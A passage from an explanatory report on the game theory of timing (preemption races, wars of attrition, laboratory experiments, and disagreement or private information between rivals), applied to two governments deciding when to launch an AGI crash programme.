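The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether a second mover hurts or helps the first. In Weeds's patent race, a second mover can only hurt the first. Mason and Weeds later found that uncertainty never lowers the threshold for a preemptive first move as long as the follower's entry reduces the leader's income. When the follower's entry helps the leader, uncertainty can hasten the first move, but the effect is small. If the leader's income in the two-firm example rose from 2x to 3x when the follower arrived, raising the volatility from 0 to 0.3 would lower the first threshold only from 1.43 to 1.41.

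In the 2005 paper, uncertainty can also hasten the first move by leading two firms to invest one after the other instead of together. The first investment then comes sooner and the second later. In those cases, the leader again gains from being followed. Two governments that each want AGI for its military advantage are unlikely to benefit from the other's success, so Weeds's assumption probably suits them better.

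In all of these models, both firms watch the same fluctuating value, and a firm learns nothing extra by going second. By contrast, Huisman and colleagues review a model in which a follower learns whether the market is good by watching what happens to the leader. The firms then race or hold back depending on how the advantage of going first compares with the value of that free information.

### A laboratory test

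Real investors rarely reveal how long they would have waited without competition, but an experimenter can test the same people with and without it. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, did this with 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student watched a line on a screen that showed the value of an investment. The value started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 per cent five times a second. At every step there was a small chance that the opportunity would vanish, which gave the students a reason not to wait for ever.

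In each round, every student had a private cost drawn at random between 50 and 80. Students invested by pressing the space bar, and earned the current value minus their cost. They played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three, then another 10 alone. In the group rounds, only the first to invest earned anything, and students did not learn until the end of the round whether someone else had invested before them.

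Half of the students faced conditions that made waiting moderately valuable, and the other half faced conditions that made it more valuable. In theory, a student playing alone should have waited until the value was 1.5 times the cost in the first case and 1.8 times in the second, or 97.5 and 117 for a cost of 65. A student with two rivals should have invested at about 70 in both cases.

Competition led the students to invest earlier. The median value at which they invested was 66 or 67 in groups, compared with about 80 and 87 when they played alone. As the theory predicts, the difference between the two sets of conditions had a large effect on students playing alone but no detectable effect on those competing. The student with the lowest cost invested first about 80 per cent of the time, and the one with the highest cost did so less than 5 per cent of the time.

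The theory did less well in other respects. Lone investors mostly moved earlier than they should have, so competition made less difference than predicted. Competing students with high costs should have settled for smaller profits than those with low costs, but most seem to have aimed for roughly the same profit whatever their cost, which lost them very little money. The profit they aimed for also shrank over the rounds, whereas equilibrium behaviour would have stayed the same. In the published version of *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) kept the main conclusions but described the support for the prediction about costs as more qualified.

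The students' behaviour supports the claim that competition makes investors less sensitive to the value of waiting, but the experiment didn't directly test the effect of larger swings in the investment's value. That value moved by 3 per cent a step under both sets of conditions, which differed in how fast it tended to grow and how likely it was to vanish. The losers got nothing, so the game is closer to a patent race than to a market with room for a follower.

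In the final 10 rounds, the students were alone again and had no reason to hurry. When waiting was moderately valuable, they invested at about the same level as in their first solo rounds. When waiting was most valuable, the average value at which they invested fell from 96 before the competitive rounds to 79 afterwards. The theory does not cover this drop, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to the competition in between.

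## When each side wants the other to move first

If the two states in the main example somehow reached year 12 without either one moving, they would be in a war of attrition. Biologists studied this kind of game before economists did.

### How long an animal should hold out

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed contests that animals settle by display instead of fighting. Two animals posture at each other until one gives up. The one prepared to continue longer wins, and both lose the time and energy the contest takes.

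Maynard Smith looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy. Once almost every animal in a population follows such a strategy, a rare mutant that behaves differently cannot do better. No fixed limit on spending is stable in this sense. Suppose the prize is worth 20 and every animal gives up after spending 5. Each wins half of its contests and gains 5 on average. A mutant that stays a moment longer always wins and gains 15. If every animal instead gives up only after spending more than 10, each loses more than it gains on average, and a mutant that gives up immediately does better.

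An animal therefore has to be unpredictable. In the stable strategy, the loss it is prepared to accept follows an exponential distribution, with an average equal to the value of the prize. The animals gain nothing on average, because their contests use up as much as they win. Maynard Smith explained that a population competing for food in this way need not starve, because the prize is only the difference between winning and losing. A bird that loses a territory can usually breed somewhere else, so it was competing only for the extra offspring that the better territory would have allowed. In a timing game, the prize is likewise the gap between following and leading, F(t) − L(t), not the whole value of the technology.

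An animal also gains nothing by showing how long it will go on. Bluffing would not work, because every animal would signal that it would never stop. An honest signal helps the opponent, which can outlast any animal that reveals it will stop soon. Maynard Smith cited a study of Siamese fighting fish that fits these predictions fairly well. The contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end.

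### How fast each side gives in

*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) works out the equilibria for a much wider range of payoffs, including those of unequal players. In its game, the leader's payoff, L(t), falls over time, and conceding means moving first and accepting that payoff.

Consider a player that holds out for a little longer. It pays a cost of c per year for doing so, and it wins a prize of V if the rival concedes in the meantime. If the rival concedes at a rate of h per year, waiting is worth h × V per year. The player is willing to hold out only if this at least equals c, and it randomises only if the two are equal, so

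h = c / V

In the earlier notation, the prize is F(t) − L(t) and the yearly loss from waiting is −L′(t), the speed at which the leader payoff falls, so the rate is −L′(t) / (F(t) − L(t)).

With a prize of 20 and a cost of 2 a year, each player concedes at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Since either may concede, the standoff ends at a rate of 20 per cent a year and lasts 5 years on average. Each player therefore spends 10 on average, which equals its expected winnings from an even chance at the prize. About 14 per cent of these contests last more than 10 years, by which time each player has spent the full value of the prize. Neither has made a mistake by continuing, because neither can recover what it has spent, and next year's costs and prospects are the same as in the first year.

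The same formula applies to the main example. In year 12 the leader payoff is falling at 12 points a year and the prize is 11, so each state starts its crash programme at a rate of 12/11, or slightly more than 1 a year. But by about year 12.3, leading is worth nothing. If never starting is also worth nothing, neither state will start after that. Each has only a 27 per cent chance of starting before then, so there is a 54 per cent chance that neither ever starts, although both would have gained if either had.

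Hendricks and colleagues show that this outcome arises only if, at exactly the same time, both players' payoffs from leading fall to the value of never moving. Suppose instead that A could still gain from leading for one month after B's chance to gain had ended. B would certainly not start during that month, so A would have no reason to wait and would start immediately. B would foresee this and not start shortly before that month either. The same reasoning works backwards to year 12, so A starts then and B gets 15. Having more time left to act than the other player can therefore be a disadvantage in a war of attrition with a foreseeable end.

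The leader payoff may also fluctuate instead of falling steadily. Steg and Thijssen found that the rate at which players concede then depends on how fast they expect that payoff to fall.

### Unequal players and immediate surrender

The formula implies, oddly, that the player who values the prize more concedes faster. Suppose the prize is worth 40 to A and 20 to B, and holding out costs each of them 2 a year. A will randomise only if B concedes at a rate of 2/40, or 5 per cent a year. B will randomise only if A concedes at 2/20, or 10 per cent a year. A therefore concedes twice as fast as B and gives in first two times out of three. This happens because each player's rate must keep the other indifferent, and B, with less to win, needs a higher chance that its rival will concede. For the same reason, a player with lower waiting costs than its rival concedes faster.

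In other equilibria, one side gives up at once. If B is certain that A will hold out for as long as necessary, B should concede immediately, so A never has to carry out its threat. Equally, A may be the one to concede at once. Hendricks and colleagues found a range of equilibria between these extremes, in which one player concedes at the outset with some probability and, if it doesn't, both go on to concede at the usual rates. Only one player can have a chance of conceding at the outset, because if both did, each would rather wait a moment to see whether the other conceded.

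The payoffs alone do not show which of these equilibria to expect. The players may use some visible difference between them to settle which one they play. Maynard Smith proved that a rule such as "the first to arrive stays and the latecomer leaves" can be evolutionarily stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in a long contest. In an experiment he cites, a male hamadryas baboon left a female to the male that had met her first. When the experimenter reversed the males' roles with another female, their behaviour reversed too. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found that irrelevant differences can also support very unequal behaviour when each contestant privately knows how much it wants the prize.

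Another approach is to allow a small chance that a player will never concede, perhaps because its leaders are stubborn or cannot back down politically. In *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson showed that this can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player (for instance, the more impatient one) concedes immediately.

Suppose each of the unequal players above has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn, since ordinary players gradually give in. If A concedes at 10 per cent a year, B can be sure after 46 years that a surviving A is stubborn. At 5 per cent a year, B would have to survive 92 years before A could be sure about it. These dates have to coincide, because an ordinary B would give up as soon as it knew A was stubborn, and an ordinary A would therefore hold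 out until then. B can make up the difference only by conceding at the outset with a probability of 90 per cent. If the chance of stubbornness is 1 in 10,000, that probability rises to 99 per cent. So B, which values the prize less, now almost always gives in first.

Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, extended this result to players who know only their own valuation of the prize. The player that others *expect* to value the prize less almost always gives in at once, even if it actually values the prize more, so players have reason to work at looking determined. Myatt obtained the same result by allowing a small chance that a player cannot quit, by imposing a very distant time limit, and by making the winner lose more the longer it had planned to hold out. The surrender is immediate only when these changes are extremely small. With larger changes, the player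 that looks weaker gives in quickly but not instantly, and players who look almost equally strong may still fight.

If Myatt is right, a war of attrition between visibly unequal rivals should end almost as soon as it begins, so long standoffs between them need another explanation. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022) offer a possible one in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*. They study two firms in a fluctuating market, each of which would like the other to leave. They found an equilibrium in which unequal firms hold out against each other, which earlier researchers had concluded would never happen in such a market. The firm that would get less for its assets might leave whenever the market falls to a certain level. If it stays and the market falls further, the other firm leaves for certain. But they acknowledge that they have added to the possible equilibria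 without choosing among them.

### When the first mover tests the idea for both

A player may also prefer to go second because it can learn from the first player's move. In *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003), two firms consider a project that may be good or bad. Both believe it is good with probability p. When one firm invests, both immediately learn the truth, so the second firm can choose to invest only if the project is good.

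Investing costs I. A good project brings in U_L for the leader and a smaller amount, U_F, for the follower, while a bad project brings in nothing. The leader always pays the cost, so it expects

L(p) = pU_L − I

The follower pays only if the project is good, so it expects

F(p) = p(U_F − I)

These are equal when

p = I / (U_L − U_F + I)

With I = 10, U_L = 40 and U_F = 25, this is 10/25, or 0.4.

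| Chance that the project is good | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 5.25 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 9 |

Below 0.4, avoiding the risk of a bad project is worth more than the leader's larger share, so each firm would rather follow. Above 0.4, each would rather lead. If two firms judge the odds differently, one could prefer to lead while the other prefers to follow.

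The firms' belief, p, changes as news arrives. Suppose that signals about the project come once every five years on average, that each is right 60 per cent of the time, and that the discount rate is 10 per cent. By Thijssen and colleagues' formula, a firm that did not have to worry about a rival would invest once p reached about 0.3. If p is 0.35, investing is already worthwhile, but each firm wants the other to do it, so they are in a war of attrition. One good signal raises p to 0.45, and the firms start competing to be first. If the signal is bad instead, p falls to 0.26 and neither firm wants to invest.

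So good news can end a standoff by starting a race. In a worked example by Thijssen and colleagues, the firms also become more willing to go first as the race approaches. Each invests with a probability of 45 per cent when good signals outnumber bad ones by one, and 76 per cent when they outnumber them by two. The race would begin when the difference reached three.

Frequent news can prevent the standoff, because a firm that will soon learn the answer from public news gains little from a rival's experiment. If signals in the example came more than once a year, a firm with no rival would wait until p was above 0.4 before investing. By then, leading would already be better than following, so there would be no period in which going first was worthwhile but each firm preferred that the other do it.

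Thijssen and colleagues found that better information can lower total welfare, which in their model includes the benefits to customers. One reason is that it can make collisions more common. News comes in jumps, so a good signal pushes p some way past 0.4 instead of exactly to it. The firms are then in the same position as rivals who notice a prize late, and both may invest at once. Suppose a joint investment in a good project would bring each firm 30. If p starts at 0.35 and signals are right 60 per cent of the time, a good signal leads to a collision about 15 per cent of the time. If signals are right 70 per cent of the time, that rises to 54 per cent. When both firms invest in a project that turns out to be bad, each loses the cost of investing, so the total loss is doubled.

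In one of the paper's numerical cases, welfare with two competing firms falls as the reliability of signals rises from about 57 to 63 per cent, then begins to rise again because the firms make fewer bad investments. In 2,000 simulations of varied markets, Thijssen and colleagues also found that two competing firms produced more welfare than a single firm when information was poor, and less when it was good. A single firm waits for good information and takes full advantage of it, whereas competing firms still hurry to invest. These results are numerical and cover only cases that begin with a preemption game. Thijssen and colleagues leave the welfare effects of wars of attrition for future work, although they expect firms in them to invest too late.

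### An experiment on leaving a market

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013), in *War of Attrition*, tested the theory by having nearly 200 people play 3,800 of these games. Randomly paired players acted as two firms in a market too small for both. Each firm took in 100 points a second while they shared the market. If one left, the other took in 400 a second from then on. The round had a 1 per cent chance of ending each second.

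Each player had a cost per second that the other could not see. Costs ranged from 95 to 405 in half of the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the other half. A player with a cost below 100 made money even while sharing the market, so it had no reason to leave. These players have the same role as the stubborn ones in the theory, and their presence leaves only one equilibrium in which both players follow the same rule. They made up about 2 per cent of players with the narrow range of costs and about 14 per cent with the wide range. The theory predicts that players give in sooner when their rival is more likely to be one who will never leave. It predicts that a player with a cost of 250 will hold out for about 30 seconds with the narrow range and 23 with the wide range.

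The results fitted the theory well. In the second half of each session, among rounds long enough to test the prediction, the player with the higher cost left first in 76 per cent and the player with the lower cost in 18 per cent. The rest ended before anyone left. When the two costs were far apart, the player with the higher cost almost always left first. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero, and players did give in sooner when costs came from the wide range. It made no detectable difference whether the instructions described staying in the market as losing money or as giving up a chance to earn it elsewhere.

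Earlier experiments were less favourable. In one that Oprea and colleagues mention, one of three players had to volunteer to bear a cost, and everyone knew everyone else's payoffs. The player who should have volunteered did so only 41 per cent of the time. Oprea and colleagues' own experiment supports the idea that the player with more to lose from waiting gives in first. But its players knew only their own costs and neither had a reputation for strength, so it did not test the odd prediction about unequal players or Myatt's claim about reputation.

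### Two standoffs over AGI

States might end up in a war of attrition over AGI if each waits for a rival to pay for discoveries it can copy. Suppose nobody knows whether a particular approach will lead to AGI, and finding out requires an enormous training run or years of research. A state that expects to learn the result through publications, products or espionage could save its money until the rival has tried. The model by Thijssen and colleagues would then provide a basis for the "fast follower" view that Mueller considers possible for China.

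How long such a state holds back depends on how well it can copy. In the example, leading is better than following only once p reaches 0.4. If copying became easier and raised the follower's income from 25 to 35, this threshold would rise to 0.67. If better security at the leader's laboratories lowered that income to 15 instead, the threshold would fall to 0.29. So a state that protects its discoveries gives its rival more reason to race rather than wait. If the leader could shut the follower out completely, following would be worth nothing, and each state would want to lead as soon as p passed 0.25.

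The model also assumes that the follower learns the truth as soon as the leader invests. Thijssen and colleagues argue that a delay would only reduce the value of following. In a contest over AGI, that reduction could be large, because a state might not learn that an approach works until its rival has the finished system.

The other standoff could arise after both states have started to race. Each may think the pace is dangerous and want someone to slow down, but prefer that the other do it. Here the first mover is the state that slows down. It gives up ground to its rival, while both benefit from the lower risk. (A state that is behind may want a pause for other reasons.)

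Li (2026), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, studies a similar problem, in which several players wait for one of them to pay for something that benefits all. A player that values the benefit at v, would have to pay c for it, and discounts the future at a rate r is willing to wait only if the others are likely enough to pay soon. Their combined rate must be at least

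r(v − c) / c

With a cost of 10 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, a player that values the benefit at 30 will wait if the others pay at a rate of 10 per cent a year. One that values it at 50 needs a rate of 20 per cent, because it loses more from delay. The players that care most therefore give in soonest, whereas they tend to hold out longest in a contest for a prize that only the winner gets.

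Li shows that if others believe a player is likely to value the benefit highly, they wait longer for that player to act, which leads it to act sooner. By that logic, the government with the greater reputation for worrying about AI risk would come under more pressure to slow down first, so both governments would have a reason to play down their fears. With more than two players, some may not consider acting until the others have held out for a while.

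Li's model matches a slowdown imperfectly, because in the model one player's payment provides the whole benefit and ends the game. If one state slowed down while the other kept racing, much of the danger could remain, and the first state could speed up again. A state gains less from going first the less it can reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If that gain is smaller than what it would lose by slowing down, it won't do so on its own, however long the other holds out.

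## What changes when the rivals expect the payoff at different times

Suppose State A still expects a crash programme to be worth most in year 6, while State B expects the peak in year 10. B's leader payoff is the same curve, moved four years to the right:

L_B(t) = 40 − (t − 10)²

Following is still worth 15 to each state. Each knows the other's forecast and thinks it is wrong.

B's leader payoff does not reach 15 until year 5, so B would rather follow than lead before then. A can therefore wait until just before year 5. A expects to get 39 by leading then, only 1 point less than if it had no rival.

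| A expects the peak in | B expects the peak in | First move | Who moves | First mover expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | Year 6 | Year 1 | Either | 15 |
| Year 6 | Year 7 | Just before year 2 | A | 24 |
| Year 6 | Year 8 | Just before year 3 | A | 31 |
| Year 6 | Year 10 | Just before year 5 | A | 39 |
| Year 6 | Year 12 | Year 6 | A | 40 |
| Year 10 | Year 10 | Year 5 | Either | 15 |

Long timelines work like the handicaps described earlier. The state with short timelines (A) moves at its rival's (B's) preemption date or at its own best date, whichever comes first. One year of disagreement raises A's expected payoff from 15 to 24. Beyond five years, more disagreement makes no difference to A, because B no longer threatens to move before A's best date.

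If both states expected the peak in year 10, the first move would also come in year 5. A's shorter timelines therefore determine which state moves first, but they bring the move forward only if the gap between the two states' expected peaks is more than five years. If both states expected the peak in year 12, for instance, one of them would start in year 7, whereas A starts in year 6.

The two states also disagree about how well A has done. By B's forecast, a programme launched just before year 5 is worth only 15, and A would have gained 25 more by waiting until year 10. The states' combined payoff is 54 out of a possible 55 if A is right, but only 30 if B is right, which is as low as in a race between two states that agree. So disagreement prevents the usual waste only if the state with short timelines has the better forecast.

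### An optimist against a realist

In this example, B's preemption date does not depend on A's forecast, because leading is worth the same to B no matter how soon A would follow. Whalley and Zhang (2019), in *The Impact of Optimism on the Order and Timing of Entry*, study a case where it does. They use the model of two firms in a fluctuating market, but while both firms see the same demand today, they disagree about how fast it will grow.

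This example uses the same numbers as before, an income of 2x for a lone firm and a volatility of 0.3. A realist expects demand to grow by 2 per cent a year on average, and an optimist expects 3 per cent.

Whalley and Zhang's first proposition is that an optimist follows its rival into the market sooner than a realist does, investing when demand reaches 10.6 rather than 11.2. Their second is that a firm becomes less willing to lead as its rival becomes more optimistic. If the realist went first, the optimist would soon follow, leaving the realist less time alone in the market. The realist's value as a follower stays the same, because the optimist has already invested by then.

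The realist is therefore willing to lead only once demand reaches 3.51, compared with 3.40 if its rival were also a realist. The optimist is willing to lead from 3.05 but does not invest that early, because it would ideally wait until 5.3 and the realist will not preempt it before 3.51. So the optimist invests first, but later than the first investment would have come if both firms had been realists.

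| Optimist's growth forecast | First investment if both are optimists | First investment if the rival is a realist |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no optimism) | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 3% | 3.15 | 3.51 |
| 4% | 2.91 | 3.62 |

The first investment comes earlier when both firms are optimistic and later when only one is. The delay is small here, since the rise from 3.40 to 3.51 is about 3 per cent, less than demand typically moves in a week at this volatility.

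Average demand would take about 40 years to rise from 3.4 to 11.2 at 3 per cent growth and about 60 years at 2 per cent, so the firms' forecasts differ by about 20 years. But the firms can watch demand and invest when it reaches a certain level instead of acting on a forecast date, which probably explains why their forecasts matter so little. Similarly, two governments that each planned to start "once AI systems do half of our own researchers' work" might disagree by years about when that will happen, but the disagreement would affect their plans less than if they had to choose a calendar date.

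The second result does not hold if the realist poses no real threat. The optimist then invests at its own ideal level of demand, which falls as its optimism grows. Suppose a firm alone in the market earned only 1.2x instead of 2x, and the optimist expected 4 per cent growth. The realist would never want to lead, because a short period alone in the market would not make up for investing early. The optimist could therefore wait until demand reached its ideal level of 8.3. If it expected 4.5 per cent growth, it would invest at 8.1.

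Optimism can also outweigh a cost disadvantage. If both firms were realists, a firm with costs 5 per cent higher than its rival's would go second. If it expects 3 per cent growth and its rival expects 2 per cent, it goes first, at a demand of about 3.4. Whalley and Zhang found that optimism changes the order most easily when demand is not very volatile and when sharing the market cuts profits sharply. Pires and Santos-Pinto (2020), in *Overconfidence and Timing of Entry*, reached a similar conclusion using a model in which firms have private information about their costs. A slightly overconfident firm is more likely than a rational one to lead when the cost difference is moderate.

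An optimist can benefit even when its forecast is wrong. If the realist's forecast is correct, the optimist's position is worth about 57 when it invests, and the realist's is worth about 56. The optimist gains because the realist lets it wait longer than another realist would.

All of this depends on the rivals continuing to disagree. Whalley and Zhang treat optimism as a fixed trait and cite evidence that people who become self-employed were unusually optimistic beforehand. A government's forecast is probably less stable, because it can change with an election, an intelligence report or a single striking laboratory result.

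### Disagreement about whether a project will work

Two states may also disagree about whether a particular approach will lead to AGI at all. In the model by Thijssen and colleagues, both firms always agree on the probability that a project is good. With the numbers used earlier, each firm prefers to lead if that probability is above 0.4 and to follow if it is below.

Suppose instead that A puts the probability at 0.6 and B puts it at 0.3. A expects 14 from leading and 9 from following, while B expects 2 from leading and 4.5 from following. A wants to lead and B wants A to lead, so they don't compete to move first.

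For one rival to want to lead and the other to follow, their forecasts need only fall on opposite sides of 0.4. The size of the gap matters much less. If A's estimate is 0.41 and B's is 0.39, they barely disagree, yet A wants to lead and B wants to follow. If A's is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, they disagree a great deal, but both want to lead, so they race.

Disagreement can end a standoff as well as prevent a race. Two states that both put the probability at 0.35 are in a war of attrition. If B lowers its estimate to 0.2, it expects to lose 2 by going first, so A can no longer hope that B will give in. If news is rare, A has little to gain from further delay and might as well go ahead.

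A division of roles like this may not last if the first mover delays. News that both states accept can make the more sceptical one want to lead too, even if they still disagree. If signals are right 60 per cent of the time, one good signal raises B's estimate from 0.3 to 0.39, and a second raises it to 0.49. A would still be more confident, but both would now want to lead.

### When a state misjudges its rival

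So far, each state has known what the other expects. Suppose instead that A wrongly believes B also expects the peak in year 6. A then expects B to be ready to start in year 1, so it starts then. A gets 15 instead of the 39 it could have had by waiting, even though B did not want to lead until four years later.

B cannot easily correct A's mistake by announcing that it expects AGI much later, because a state with short timelines would have good reason to announce the same thing. If A believed the announcement and waited until year 5, but B really expected the peak in year 6, B could start just before A and get 39. A would therefore need evidence that is hard for B to fake, such as a visible lack of the chips and power stations that a crash programme requires.

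A loses just as much from the opposite mistake. If A thinks B expects the peak in year 12, A plans to wait until year 6. But if B expects it in year 10 and knows A's plan, B can start just before year 6. B expects to get almost 24 by doing this, which is more than it expects from following. A then gets 15.

B has less to lose from misjudging A. Suppose B wrongly thinks A also expects the peak in year 10. B then expects one of them to start in year 5, but A starts slightly earlier. B still gets 15 as the follower, the same payoff it expected from either role. Good information about the rival's timelines is therefore worth more to the state with short timelines, whose payoff depends on how long it can safely wait.

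### When the doubter changes its mind

Suppose that A has judged B correctly and is waiting for year 5. In year 3, a striking result convinces B that A was right. Both states now expect the peak in year 6, and leading immediately is worth 31 to each. States with these beliefs would have started two years earlier, in year 1.

Once its rival comes to agree with A, the two states are in the same position as two rivals who notice a prize late. By the formula for collisions, there is about a 35 per cent chance that both start at the same moment and get nothing. Each state's average payoff is now 15, so the rival's change of mind has lost A 24 points. A could wait only because the two disagreed, and waiting left it exposed if the disagreement suddenly ended.

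A more gradual change in B's forecast would be less dangerous. If B moved its forecast from year 10 to year 9, its preemption date would move from year 5 to year 4, and A would start a year sooner. The rivals risk a collision when B's new preemption date has already passed, which happens in year 3 if B's new forecast for the peak is earlier than year 8.

A can allow for this risk in advance. By waiting in year t, it gains L′(t) a year. If it thinks B will come round to its view at a rate of h a year, it also risks losing L(t) − 15, because a contest after B's change of mind is worth only 15 on average. A should therefore start when

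h = L′(t) / (L(t) − 15)

In year 5 the right-hand side is about 8 per cent a year, so A keeps to its plan if it thinks B's chance of coming round is lower than that. If A puts the chance at 19 per cent a year, it should start in year 4, and at 37.5 per cent, in year 3. So even a state whose rival is openly sceptical may have reason to hurry if it expects the evidence to become public soon.

If A instead adopted B's view, both states would expect the peak in year 10, and neither would want to lead before year 5. A collision becomes likely only if the two states come to agree on the earlier date.

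### When each side's intentions are private

In practice, a state will rarely be sure what its rival expects. In several models, this uncertainty reduces the pressure to move first.

Hendricks analysed two firms that can each be either an innovator, which can adopt a technology first, or an imitator, which can only copy. Each firm knows its own type but not the other's. A state that expects the payoff late enough would behave like an imitator for many years, even if it could lead.

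Suppose the innovators were certain to adopt at the preemption date. A firm that let the date pass would then convince its rival that it was an imitator, and the rival would feel safe waiting for the best date to adopt. But this would give an innovator a reason to let the date pass, pretend to be an imitator, and adopt shortly before the rival. So this cannot be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, innovators wait for a while and then adopt at random times. The longer a firm holds out, the more its rival suspects that it is an imitator.

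Hendricks's equations have a simple solution in the main example, if both states in fact expect the peak in year 6. Let q be the probability that each assigns to the other never wanting to lead. Neither state starts until the leader payoff reaches

15 + 25q

This is also the average payoff to a state willing to lead, so the state keeps a share q of the 25 points that a race would otherwise waste.

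| Chance that the rival would never lead | Earliest start | Average payoff to a state willing to lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 1 | 15 |
| 1% | Year 1.03 | 15.25 |
| 10% | Year 1.3 | 17.5 |
| 50% | Year 2.5 | 27.5 |

Small doubts therefore make little difference here. Hendricks showed that they can matter much more when the value of following also rises over time, because a player that waits then loses less if the rival goes first. Suppose both values rise at constant rates from the preemption date, and the value of following rises nine-tenths as fast as the value of leading. A 1 per cent doubt then keeps both players waiting for 63 per cent of the time between the preemption date and the best date.

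Some experimental evidence supports this. Hendricks cites a study by McKelvey and Palfrey of the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. Both gain if it continues for long enough, but each would rather end it than let the other do so on the next turn. In theory, the first player should end the game at once, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results closely fitted a model in which players thought there was a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would never end the game.

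Hendricks's firms have types that never change. In a contest over AGI, the hidden information may be each side's progress, which changes over time. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that improve an invention in random steps. Neither can see the other's progress, and either can end the contest by taking out a patent.

Each firm patents once its own invention is good enough, and its standard falls over time. Early on, the rival has probably made little progress, so a firm can wait for improvements. Later, the rival is more likely to be close to patenting, so the firm becomes willing to settle for less. If progress were public, the firms would almost immediately be willing to patent at the low standard that they approach only after a very long time when progress is secret. Secrecy therefore makes the contest last longer. The contest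 still ends sooner than it would if the firms worked as a team, at least when a firm's progress affects only its own payoff.

Hopenhayn and Squintani also found that a larger reward for winning can slow the contest. Stronger patent rights raise the value of both the invention a firm has now and the better one it might have later. When research is costly enough compared with developing the finished invention, the increase in the later invention's value can be larger, and firms delay their patents.

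A player may not know whether it has a rival. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) models competitors who enter the contest at secret, random times and learn of a rival only when that rival moves. This uncertainty also tends to reduce the waste from moving early.

Private evidence about the prize itself can have the same effect, for a different reason. In *Negative results in science*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021) consider two players who receive separate signals about a risky project. A player who can still go first must consider that its rival may have held back because it saw bad results. Each player therefore wants stronger evidence before investing, which delays the first move.

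Private information differs most clearly from disagreement in what a state learns from its rival's inaction. If the state thinks its rival may have better information, it should treat the inaction as a reason for caution, but if it thinks the rival is simply mistaken, it learns nothing. A government that expects the payoff soon might go ahead confidently against a rival whose scepticism it dismissed, but hesitate against an equally sceptical rival whose scientists it respected.

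Doubt about a rival does not always slow a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose technology becomes more profitable as they develop it but also brings a growing or constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm decides when to stop for good, and learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. In one version of the model, there is also some chance that the rival is a type that never stops, and both firms would be better off if both stopped immediately.

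If the firms have too little confidence in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each sees little point in stopping when the other will probably continue anyway. With moderate confidence, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With high confidence, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

This result seems to be the opposite of Hendricks's because the firms in the two papers have different suspicions about their rivals. Hendricks's firms can wait more safely because they suspect that their rival may never start, while restraint seems futile to Fudenberg and Koh's firms because they suspect that their rival may never stop. Uncertainty about a rival government's timelines could therefore have different effects at different stages of a race. Before either side has committed itself, the chance that the rival is sceptical helps both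 to wait. Once both are racing, the chance that the rival is a committed believer makes it harder to slow down.

Secrecy about progress can either discourage or encourage racing. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and they risk disaster when the most advanced technology gets ahead of safety research. They can sometimes keep to a safe pace without an outside authority, because each knows the other would respond if it sped up. If new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, cheating is more tempting because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

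Without secrecy, the firms in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model would rush to patent immediately rather than hold back together, so hiding progress can only help them wait. Whether secrecy would slow a contest over AGI depends on whether the two states would otherwise race or hold back together.

### When one side rushes and the other holds back

Of the two governments described at the start, one expects AGI in three years and the other in fifteen. If their leader payoffs have the same shape as in the main example, the sceptical state will not want to lead until year 10. The state that expects AGI sooner therefore starts in year 3, as it would have with no rival, and expects a payoff of 40. If both had expected AGI in three years, their preemption date would already have passed, so both would want to start immediately, with a 35 per cent chance of a collision.

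In a one-sided race, the state pursuing the programme has no competition, so it can choose its timing and could use the extra time to prepare more carefully. It looks reckless to its rival, which thinks the programme is twelve years early, but it isn't rushing by its own standards.

This outcome depends heavily on how much the sceptical state values following. In the example with peaks in years 6 and 10, following was worth 15. The next table shows what happens if both states think following is worth less.

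| Value of following | B is willing to lead from | A expects, starting just before then |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Year 5 | 39 |
| 0 | Year 3.7 | 35 |
| −20 | Year 2.3 | 26 |
| −60 | Year 0 | 4 |

In the last row, B still believes that AGI is ten years away. It expects to lose 60 by starting now, but it would lose as much by letting A go first. A therefore has to start at once, which removes almost all the benefit of the disagreement. A belief that the first state with AGI will dominate the other can thus produce an early race even when one side has long timelines. The sceptic will hold back only if it thinks being second is tolerable, perhaps because it expects to catch up or to copy the technology.

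A sceptic may also be unsure of its own forecast. Suppose B gives a 25 per cent chance to A's forecast of year 6 and a 75 per cent chance to its own of year 10. If following is again worth 15, B is willing to lead from year 4.3 instead of year 5. At even odds, B is willing to lead from year 3.4. In both cases A still has to wait, but for less time than if B were certain.

A also needs to know roughly when B will become a threat, and B must not change its mind too suddenly before A has moved. And there must be no third competitor that shares A's forecast and could lead equally well. If there were one, A would face the same pressure to start in year 1 as before, however sceptical B was.

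Even if A starts without a contest, its move may set off a race, because B might suspect that A knows something and begin a crash programme of its own.

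## Models of the AGI race and what they assume about expectations

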